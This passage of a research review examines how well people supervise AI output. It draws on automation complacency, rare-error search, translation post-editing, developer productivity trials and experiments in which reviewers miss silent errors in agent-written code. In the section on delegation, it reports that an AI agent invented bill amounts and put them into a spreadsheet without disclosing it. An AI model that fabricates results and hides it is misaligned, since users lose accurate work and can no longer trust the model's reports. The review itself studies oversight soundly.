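More automation thus improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. The evidence on workload is weaker. Workload ratings fell as automation increased in six experiments, showed no relation to it in four and rose strongly in two, and the average effect was just short of statistical significance. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings for partly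 automated cars, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

The trade-off was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. With so few experiments, these figures are uncertain, especially the second. If the pattern holds for AI, an agent that lists the aquarium's prices should leave the family better prepared for a failure than one that decides which tickets to buy.

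The correlations show only how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so a small decline could produce the same ranking as a disastrous one. Only three of the experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

The breakdowns were also total, so the participants had to do the whole task by hand. An AI system often fails in only one part of a task and does the rest as usual. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can compensate for a fault until it is too late, and argued that machines should fail obviously. On the other hand, a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying while taking over from the automation, whereas someone whose agent has got the ticket prices wrong can usually close the window and start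 again.

### Why fewer errors can be harder to find

In the previous section's models, the catch rate mostly depends on how long a person checks. The actual catch rate also depends on how common errors are, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in that study were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

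People searching for targets give up sooner when they rarely find any. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they say "nothing here" faster, look at fewer objects and become less willing to report a target. Under Lijo's formula, checks should also be shorter when errors are rare, but there the shorter check is a deliberate way to save time. Searchers in these experiments stopped early even though their task was to find the targets. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

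A more reliable AI system could therefore leave errors that are harder to catch, because its reviewers will have learned that checking seldom turns one up. Fewer errors may still get through in total. Suppose people miss a fraction $m$ of targets when half of all bags contain one, and $4m$ when only 1% do. In 1,000 bags, they miss $500m$ targets in the first case and $10 \times 4m = 40m$ in the second, which is less than a tenth as many. Greater reliability would do harm overall only if each missed error did much more damage, for instance because an organisation had abandoned its other safeguards.

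People are more likely to miss a rare kind of error, even when other kinds are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had more chances to learn what the common items looked like. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who regularly corrects an agent's dates could overlook the one price it invented.

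Some misses are accidental keypresses. People who have answered "no" many times in a row may press the same key before they can stop themselves, and in one experiment they caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Other misses are much harder to prevent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and a live display of the areas a searcher had not yet looked at. The failure of the forced delay is discouraging for attempts to improve approvals by making users wait before they can click.

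Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback, and false alarms remained rare. But in a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one, because the students had learned what to look for rather than to look more carefully at everything.

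A company could similarly plant errors in AI output to keep its reviewers alert. On this evidence, it would have to plant the kinds of errors the system makes, which is difficult if nobody knows yet what those are.

Errors in text can also be harder to recognise than the targets in these searches. Someone who looks straight at a T usually recognises it, but a wrong ticket price can look just like a right one. Looking longer will not help unless the reviewer also checks the price against another source.

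### Correcting machine translation

Translation offers the oldest direct comparison between correcting generated text and writing it, because translators can either repair a machine's sentence or write their own. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, defines post-editing as identifying and correcting the errors in a machine's translation. The machine may translate one sentence well and leave something out of the next. How much correction the output needs also depends on its use. Someone who only wants the gist may not need to correct anything, but a text for publication usually needs post-editing.

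Hans Krings, in *Repairing Texts*, which appeared in English in 2001 under the editorship of Geoffrey Koby, divided the effort of post-editing into three kinds:

- temporal effort: the time the work takes
- technical effort: the physical operations, such as deleting, inserting and moving words
- cognitive effort: the thinking needed to find a fault and decide how to repair it

According to Krings, technical and cognitive effort together determine how long it takes to correct a machine translation. Researchers can measure technical effort by recording keystrokes. Cognitive effort is harder to measure, so they infer it from signs such as pauses in typing and where the translator looks.

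The distinction matters because a correction can require a lot of one kind of effort and little of another. Suppose a medicine leaflet warns patients not to take a drug with milk, and the machine translation leaves out the "not". Fixing the error takes four keystrokes, counting the space, but finding it requires reading both sentences and comparing their meanings. A clumsy sentence may need far more typing but very little thought, because the translator sees at once what is wrong with it.

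A translator who starts from scratch reads the source, works out a translation and types it, while a post-editor compares the source with the machine's version and types only the corrections. Post-editing saves typing and some of the work of finding words, but it adds a second text to read. If the machine's sentence is bad enough, the translator may try to repair it, give up and write a new one, which takes longer than ignoring it from the start. Counting only keystrokes therefore tends to make post-editing look easier than it is, so researchers also have to compare time and cognitive effort. *Post-editing machine translation* combines several methods to compare the time, cognitive effort and strategies of post-editing with those of ordinary translation.

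A low keystroke count can also mean that the editor left errors uncorrected. Feigh cites research on AI-generated suggestions in which people were less likely to correct a mistake they had noticed if correcting it took more work.

Krings's work began as a German thesis of 1994, according to Jakobsen's *Book review* of the English edition. Language models write far more fluently than the systems of that time, so translators should have less to type. But they still have to compare the translation with the source text, and the remaining errors are rarer and harder to notice. Thinking will therefore probably take up a larger share of the effort, even if the total falls.

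Krings also examined a proposal to cut costs by giving the work to editors who didn't know the source language. Groups of translators post-edited texts with and without the original, and Krings disputes that monolingual editing would bring the promised savings. An editor without the original can smooth an awkward sentence but can't tell that a fluent one is missing a "not". Someone who reads an agent's summary without opening the web pages behind it has the same problem.

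## Experiments that compare time and effort with and without AI

Experiments with language models test whether people doing work other than translation finish sooner, or with less effort, when a machine produces the first version. Most of these experiments measure the net effect of having an AI tool, including the work of supervising it. The results range from large savings to clear losses, depending mostly on how long the task takes by hand and how hard the output is to check. People's own estimates of the effect vary less and are usually too optimistic.

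### Simple tasks with a chatbot

Yu and colleagues tested whether people save anything by giving a chatbot tasks they could easily do themselves. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, counting twice the 307 people who took part in two of the samples. They used 12 kinds of task, each in an easy and a harder version. For example, the easy sum was 27 + 56, and the harder one had seven numbers. Other tasks asked for synonyms, summaries, spelling corrections or a product review. All 24 versions take less than five minutes by hand.

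In Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page. People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt per task. Another 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
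| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90 points** | **0.62 points** |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. People predicted their unaided time fairly well but expected the chatbot to take half as long as it did. They correctly predicted that using the chatbot would take little effort, but they thought working alone would be harder than it was.

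People spent more time on the prompt than on the response, even though 41% of prompts were copies of the task instructions. Those who copied finished in 66.2 seconds on average, compared with 102.0 seconds for those who wrote their own prompt. The easy tasks took about ten seconds longer with AI because asking took more time than it saved. Someone who has to open a separate program first would probably lose more time.

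The drop in effort looks real and doesn't just reflect people feeling more successful, since it was largest for mental demand and for how hard people felt they had worked, at almost a full point each. The researchers also excluded only 2.32% of the AI group's answers as wrong or poor, compared with 4.74% of answers from people working alone, so the timing comparison leaves out a small advantage of using AI.

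### When people choose whether to use AI

In Study 1, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot if they wanted. They used it on 47% of tasks, while people in the prediction sample had said they would use it on 33%. On the easy tasks, actual use was 38% and predicted use was 20%. More than half of the people asked for a synonym for "enjoy" used the chatbot, although almost nobody in the prediction sample had said they would.

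Here, by contrast, people who used the chatbot rated their effort slightly higher than people who worked alone (2.11 versus 1.99). Time did not differ significantly.

The most likely explanation is that people turned to AI when they found a task hard. Random assignment in Study 2 made the two groups comparable, but in Study 1 people used the chatbot on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easy ones. If the chatbot lowered the effort rating of every task by 0.6 points, but people used it on tasks they would otherwise have rated 0.7 points harder than the rest, the tasks done with AI would score 0.1 points higher even though AI made each of them easier.

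Difficulty also varies between people. In Study 3, where the final tasks were all easy, people who found them difficult or felt less confident were more likely to use the chatbot. One participant couldn't think of a word, and another was "not great at math". Some people also did the work twice, writing their own summary and then asking the chatbot for its opinion.

Participants chose whether to use AI, so the higher ratings among those who did can't establish that AI can backfire, although Yu and colleagues take them as a sign that it can. It may backfire for people who do a task and then also consult the chatbot. Study 2 is much better evidence of how AI affects effort.

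Study 3 tested whether experience improves people's judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The rate for those who had started alone did not differ significantly from the rate for the questionnaire group, so the gap seems to come from using AI rather than from becoming more confident working without it.

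People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. But they answered that question after the final tasks, so some may have been justifying a choice they had just made. Some participants said they used the chatbot because it was there or because they were already using it. The whole study took place in one session, and it is not known whether such a carryover lasts for weeks.

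### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

The chatbot tasks were so short that writing a prompt could take longer than doing the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study by Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR, used tasks that took two hours on average.

Sixteen developers listed bug fixes, new features and other changes they wanted to make to open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Choosing the tasks in advance matters because AI can lead developers to produce more lines of code or more code changes without getting more done.

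Developers who could use AI mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

The researchers estimated the effect with the regression

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. The percentage change in time is $e^{\beta}-1$. Including the forecast corrects for the fact that the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that correction, tasks with AI took 34% longer. With it, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

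The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. Although the developers overestimated how useful AI was overall, they had some sense of where it was more useful. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and they weren't slowed down on the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

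### How the developers spent their time

The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, with 84 hours of usable footage. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned it up (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

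If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, about 11 of the 119 minutes (9%) go to reviewing AI output and about 5 (4%) to waiting. Together these add up to less than the 19 extra minutes, so the time spent visibly reviewing can't explain the whole slowdown. The 9% may understate the checking, however, because the researchers labeled testing and debugging separately, and developers also find faults in AI-written code by testing and debugging it.

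Developers also spent much of their effort on AI output they didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt before undoing it and starting again by hand. When they accepted code, 75% said they read every line and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

The developers' expertise probably made AI less useful to them, since it slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and a developer might know that an odd line was there for compatibility with an older version, information the AI lacked. In terms of the break-even formula, the developers could do the task quickly by hand but needed a lot of time to instruct the AI and check its work.

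The trial did not measure mental effort. In interviews, one developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, and another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. That would fit the results for simple chatbot tasks, but a few interviews are weak evidence for it.

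It is also unclear whether more practice would have helped. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others. At first, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, and that developer seemed to be faster with AI. A second developer then reported having had over 100 hours, and that developer was slower with AI. Combining the two reduced the estimated gain to roughly zero.

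The choice of tasks may have hidden some of the AI's benefits. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding large open-ended projects from the study, along with tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

The result also depends on the tools of the time. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively instead of letting it work on its own. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

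### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
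| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither new estimate is clearly different from zero, but both intervals exclude a slowdown as large as 19%. METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the true effect and thinks it probably understates how much AI helped.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do slow work for research.

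Agents also made it difficult to time tasks, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Developers who recorded the agent's whole run, instead of only the time they spent on the task themselves, would have made the agent look less useful than it was.

One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the kinds of tasks and developers that were missing and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so this is not a best guess. METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the experiment provides very little evidence of how much more.

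### Delegating a step or the whole task

How much of a task people hand over to AI may matter as much as whether they use it at all. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelance professionals for each of 16 tasks, including analysing stock data, matching invoices and designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any tools, and software recorded their screens and actions.

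AI tools appeared in 24.5% of the 48 recordings. Workers who gave the AI a specific step, such as finding ideas for a logo, were 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Workers who relied on it for the entire task were 17.7% slower.

The researchers also compared how people worked, using a language model to help divide each recording into steps and match the steps between workers. Pairs of workers without AI had 84.0% of their steps in common. Workers who delegated a step shared 76.8% of their steps with those without AI, but workers who delegated the whole task shared only 40.3%. This last group spent less time building something themselves and more time communicating with the AI, reviewing its work and debugging it.

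One reason for the extra reviewing is that people do a lot of checking without noticing when they make something by hand. Someone who fills in a spreadsheet sees each figure as they enter it, but if a program fills it in, they have to check the file for mistakes afterwards. Wang and colleagues observed that workers checked more often when a program had produced the output, whether or not AI was involved. Delegating only one step should limit these later checks to that step.

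The difference in speed is much weaker evidence than it looks, because workers chose how to use AI, and those who handed over everything tended to have less expertise. They might have been slower without AI too, and inexperience would also make it harder to correct the AI's mistakes. The percentages imply that about 12 recordings involved AI and that the worker delegated the whole task in about three of these, so a single slow worker could account for much of the result.

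The researchers also gave the tasks to AI agents working alone. The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A user who has to check every amount against the bills gains little from getting the spreadsheet sooner.

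Splitting the work between a person and an agent can avoid some of these failures. In one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the files. After a person found them, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and did the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This was only a demonstration, but it shows that a few minutes of human help can matter more than a faster agent.

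Studies of programmers who hand over more of their work to AI also show mixed results. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared developers who used coding agents with developers who used copilots, which leave more of the work to the person. The paper describes substantial implications for productivity but advises against adopting the agents immediately because of problems with the user experience. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* summarises a study of 19 developers, some of whom tried to delegate whole tasks while others worked through subtasks with the agent. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. Supplying that knowledge is part of the work of instructing an agent, and larger tasks require more of it.

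### Why AI saves time on some tasks and not others

The average saving in the chatbot experiment hides large differences between tasks. In the same randomised comparison, AI clearly saved time on six of the 24 tasks:

- writing a five-sentence product review: 89 seconds
- rewriting a longer text to make it clearer: 81 seconds
- finding five other words for "enjoy": 57 seconds
- summarising a 200-word passage: 37 seconds
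- adding seven numbers: 31 seconds
- summarising a 50-word passage: 23 seconds

AI slowed people down on five other tasks. Naming the colour made by mixing white and black took 35 seconds longer with AI, and naming an Olympic medallist took 31 seconds longer.

The answers to both kinds of task are quick to read, but the tasks differ in how long they take without help. Composing five sentences takes minutes, so a prompt is worth writing, but most people know the colour before they could finish typing the question. AI also added 22 seconds to the longer version of a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley. People who want to give their own opinion still have to read the problem and think about it, which leaves less for the AI to do.

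The savings were also large because the tasks required little checking. A participant reviewing an unspecified water bottle only had to decide whether the text sounded reasonable, while someone reviewing a bottle they owned would have to check the chatbot's claims against it, such as a claim that the lid doesn't leak.

Becker and colleagues contrast their programming trial with a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers wrote a very basic web server and were 56% faster with AI. That task came with automatic tests, so the developers could quickly find out whether their code worked. It also required almost no knowledge of an existing project, and similar code had probably appeared many times in the training data of AI models.

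| Task | Time with AI | Doing it by hand | Checking the AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product review (Yu and colleagues) | 89 seconds shorter | Compose five sentences | Read five sentences |
| Colour from white and black (Yu and colleagues) | 35 seconds longer | Recall one word | Read one word, after writing a prompt |
| Basic web server (Peng and colleagues) | 56% faster | Write a small program from scratch | Run the tests provided |
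| Changes to mature software (Becker and colleagues) | 19% longer | Edit familiar code | Read the code and test it against high standards |

The person's skill also changes the comparison, because experts need less time or effort to do the task by hand. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) compared image-editing controls created by AI with a baseline. The average rating of mental demand fell from 4.50 with the baseline to 2.50 with the AI-created controls among six people of intermediate skill, but rose slightly, from 2.33 to 2.83, among six professionals. The groups are tiny and the researchers call the comparison exploratory, but the result is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers down more on familiar tasks.

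A larger experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and received better grades. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. The 12.3% figure compares stronger models with weaker ones, so it doesn't measure how much time AI saved over working without it. It does suggest that savings grow as models improve, even when the person's part of the job stays the same.

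The translations also received better grades, so careless checking does not seem to explain the faster work. In other fields, beginners may finish sooner partly because they can't see what needs correcting.

### Why people overestimate the savings

In the chatbot experiment, people expected to save 48 seconds more than they did. In METR's first trial, the developers' estimate was about 40 percentage points too favourable, even though they had recorded how long every task took.

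People find it hard to tell whether AI saved them time, partly because they do each task only once. A developer who spends 119 minutes with AI on a bug that would have taken 100 minutes by hand can only guess at the second figure, and a difference of 19 minutes is easy to miss when tasks take anywhere from minutes to hours.

People may also mistake ease for speed. The chatbot reliably made the simple tasks feel easier, but its average effect on time was small. Yu and colleagues note that people's sense of time depends partly on how pleasant an experience is, and suggest that people underestimate the time AI takes because they have no vivid picture of using it. Neither explanation is complete, since the developers were still wrong after weeks of using AI, and the people in Study 3 became more optimistic about its speed after using it.

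General optimism about getting help doesn't seem to be the cause. People who were asked to imagine help from another participant, described as highly intelligent, expected their time to fall only from 94 to 83 seconds. People who get less enjoyment from thinking expected larger savings from help.

These beliefs affect whether people use AI. In Study 3, people who thought a task was faster to do alone were less likely to use the chatbot, so someone who overestimates the savings will probably use it on tasks where it slows them down. Overestimation also makes reported savings hard to interpret. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed, but part of that may come from extra tasks they would not have bothered to do without AI.

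## Experiments on whether reviewers find the errors

Experiments that measure how long people take rarely measure how many errors they miss. In two recent experiments on code, where the researchers knew which outputs were wrong, programmers missed more than half of the errors and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Silent errors in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build small features with a coding agent. Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent error for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The order varied between participants.

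Before handing in a feature, participants had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and that code could pass and still be wrong. Code with a silent error passed, but a visible failure caused a check to fail, and a comment beside that check pointed out the problem.

In the billing task, for example, the agent had to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled amounts. The faulty version ignored refunds. A participant who entered a $20 charge and a $20 refund would get a balance of $20 instead of zero. A test with a cancelled charge could not reveal the error, and rerunning the supplied example might not either.

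Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), with one result missing. The rate depended heavily on the error. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The overall rate of 39% is an average over six errors, so a different six could have given a very different figure.

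### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used each participant's prompts, tests and edits to reconstruct how they had checked the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, the participant did more than the compulsory checks. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Silent errors left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
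| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the error, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Generic checking included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Participants who did this had not considered how the particular feature could go wrong, though the number of tests they ran or messages they sent might suggest a diligent review. When people ran a test that exposed the error, they noticed it in 30 of 35 cases.

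People did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. They were better at interpreting their tests in the second round, when they recognised 19 of the 20 errors they had exposed, compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant said this made them think there might be "a trap in the questions", so the second-round rate comes partly from people who suspected that the researchers were planting errors. The first-round rate of 28% is probably the better guide for people without that suspicion.

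### Confidence and effort

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they chose 4 or 5, so rejecting every solution rated 3 or less would have caught only nine failures. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent error and 4.12 when they had not. It also varied little with task difficulty, ranging from 3.83 to 4.50 across tasks with success rates from 8% to 75%.

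Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the error. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because one person's 4 could mean the same amount of checking as another's 3. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding an error may have made them feel more thorough.

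Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference does not mean that five more minutes of checking would have found the error.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers each judged up to ten assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the result must meet, for example that a list is in order. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the code because they are shorter. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly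 rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one, so finding a fault took longer than missing one, even though they didn't have to repair anything.

It is less clear how hard this checking felt. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every task, but their paper does not report the scores. The questionnaire might not have captured all of the effort anyway. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), White, Rose and colleagues had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with a chatbot available. While reading, the students pressed a button every time a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated. Slower presses indicated a higher workload.

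With the chatbot, the students responded 11.2% more slowly, but their ratings of their own workload (NASA-TLX) did not change. They also understood the code no better, although most scored near the maximum with or without the chatbot. One possible reason the ratings did not match the slower responses is that the students filled in the questionnaire after a quiz they took without the chatbot. Something other than checking may also have slowed the students, since a chat window gives people more to read and a second place to look.

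### Who finds errors, and when

Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures for those two groups represent roughly two errors out of 12 and eight out of 14. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so the people most likely to miss an error had little sense that they needed help.

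Kaufman and colleagues, however, found no link between programming experience and accuracy. The results may differ because the tasks did. Judging a single assertion is a small logic puzzle, whereas reviewing a feature also involves thinking of tests, writing them and correcting the code.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore trust, which would fit the complacency that earlier research found with reliable machines.

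The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people and differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The drop to 9% is also suspiciously large. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent errors, and if alertness had just worn off, people should have returned to about that rate. Chance probably explains part of the gap.

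The researchers also hoped to detect good checking from physical signals. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of the watch's measures reliably distinguished successful tasks from failures, or correct code from faulty code, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Eye movements gave contradictory results. Across all tasks, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they fixed the error, but when the researchers compared each person's success with the same person's failure, the pattern reversed.

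Pauses in typing were more promising. On tasks where participants fixed the silent error, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking then. But in an office, a reviewer who stopped to answer the phone would produce the same pause, so software could not easily use pauses to tell whether a reviewer was paying attention.

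### When light checking is sensible

Some of these failures may have been reasonable choices. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been right before. One user who accepted work without examining it called this a problem of discipline, not of awareness. A participant in the later experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Nobody would lose money if the billing code was wrong, and under the break-even formula a check is not worth doing when a missed error does almost no harm.

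This could explain why people checked so little, but not why they were so confident. Someone who knowingly skips a check has no reason to be sure that the solution meets every requirement. Participants seemed to know when they had checked less, since they rated their thoroughness at 3.49 on average when they missed the error and 4.14 when they fixed it, but their confidence barely reflected this difference.

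Participants may have trusted the agent rather than their own checks. If an agent is right nine times out of ten, a confidence of 4 out of 5 is fair even without a check. But 26 of the 36 participants had left a silent error in their code in the first round, and then saw their results. In the second round, their average confidence in solutions with errors they had missed was still 3.94, a drop from 4.12 that could easily be chance.

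Light checking can therefore be a good choice, but making that choice requires a realistic idea of the error rate, which these participants seem to have lacked. Some interviewed users also said they sometimes checked less without choosing to. One said they might not even notice doing it when busy, and another started paying attention again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A laboratory study cannot show whether the participants would have been as careless with their employer's billing system.

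### Asking a question before people accept an output

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can go on. In AI tools, it can be a question that the user must answer before accepting an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

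Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an AI's plan, meaning the list of steps it proposes to follow. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

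- **No question (60 people):** participants clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions (45 people):** they picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- **What if (50 people):** they picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

The researchers measured overreliance from the feedback that participants then wrote on the output. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. But neither question differed significantly from a button with no question.

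Another analysis in the same paper conflicts with this result. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, which is the reverse of the raw ranking. In this analysis people were also more accurate on faulty drafts than on sound ones, again the reverse of the raw results. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the other way round, but the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent and does not explain the reversal. The benefit of the assumptions question therefore remains uncertain.

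Overall workload, measured with five of the NASA-TLX scales, did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When participants rated the questions themselves, they found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together. They also rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone, although the pair did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question could help. One had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking. The question led them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source. In the programming study, more than half of the failures came from people who checked without looking for a risk specific to the task. A question that directs people to such a risk could be worth testing there too.

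### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Getting people to question AI output more often can backfire, because reviewers also reject correct work. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, and reviewers judge them as accurately as the programmers judged assertions. They would catch 49 of the 100 wrong outputs but reject 234 of the right ones. They would therefore judge 715 outputs correctly, compared with 900 if they accepted everything. Reviewers would probably reject fewer outputs if errors were this rare, since people become less willing to report rare targets, but they would then also miss more errors.

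A person and an AI together can thus do worse than the AI alone. To find out how often this happens, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

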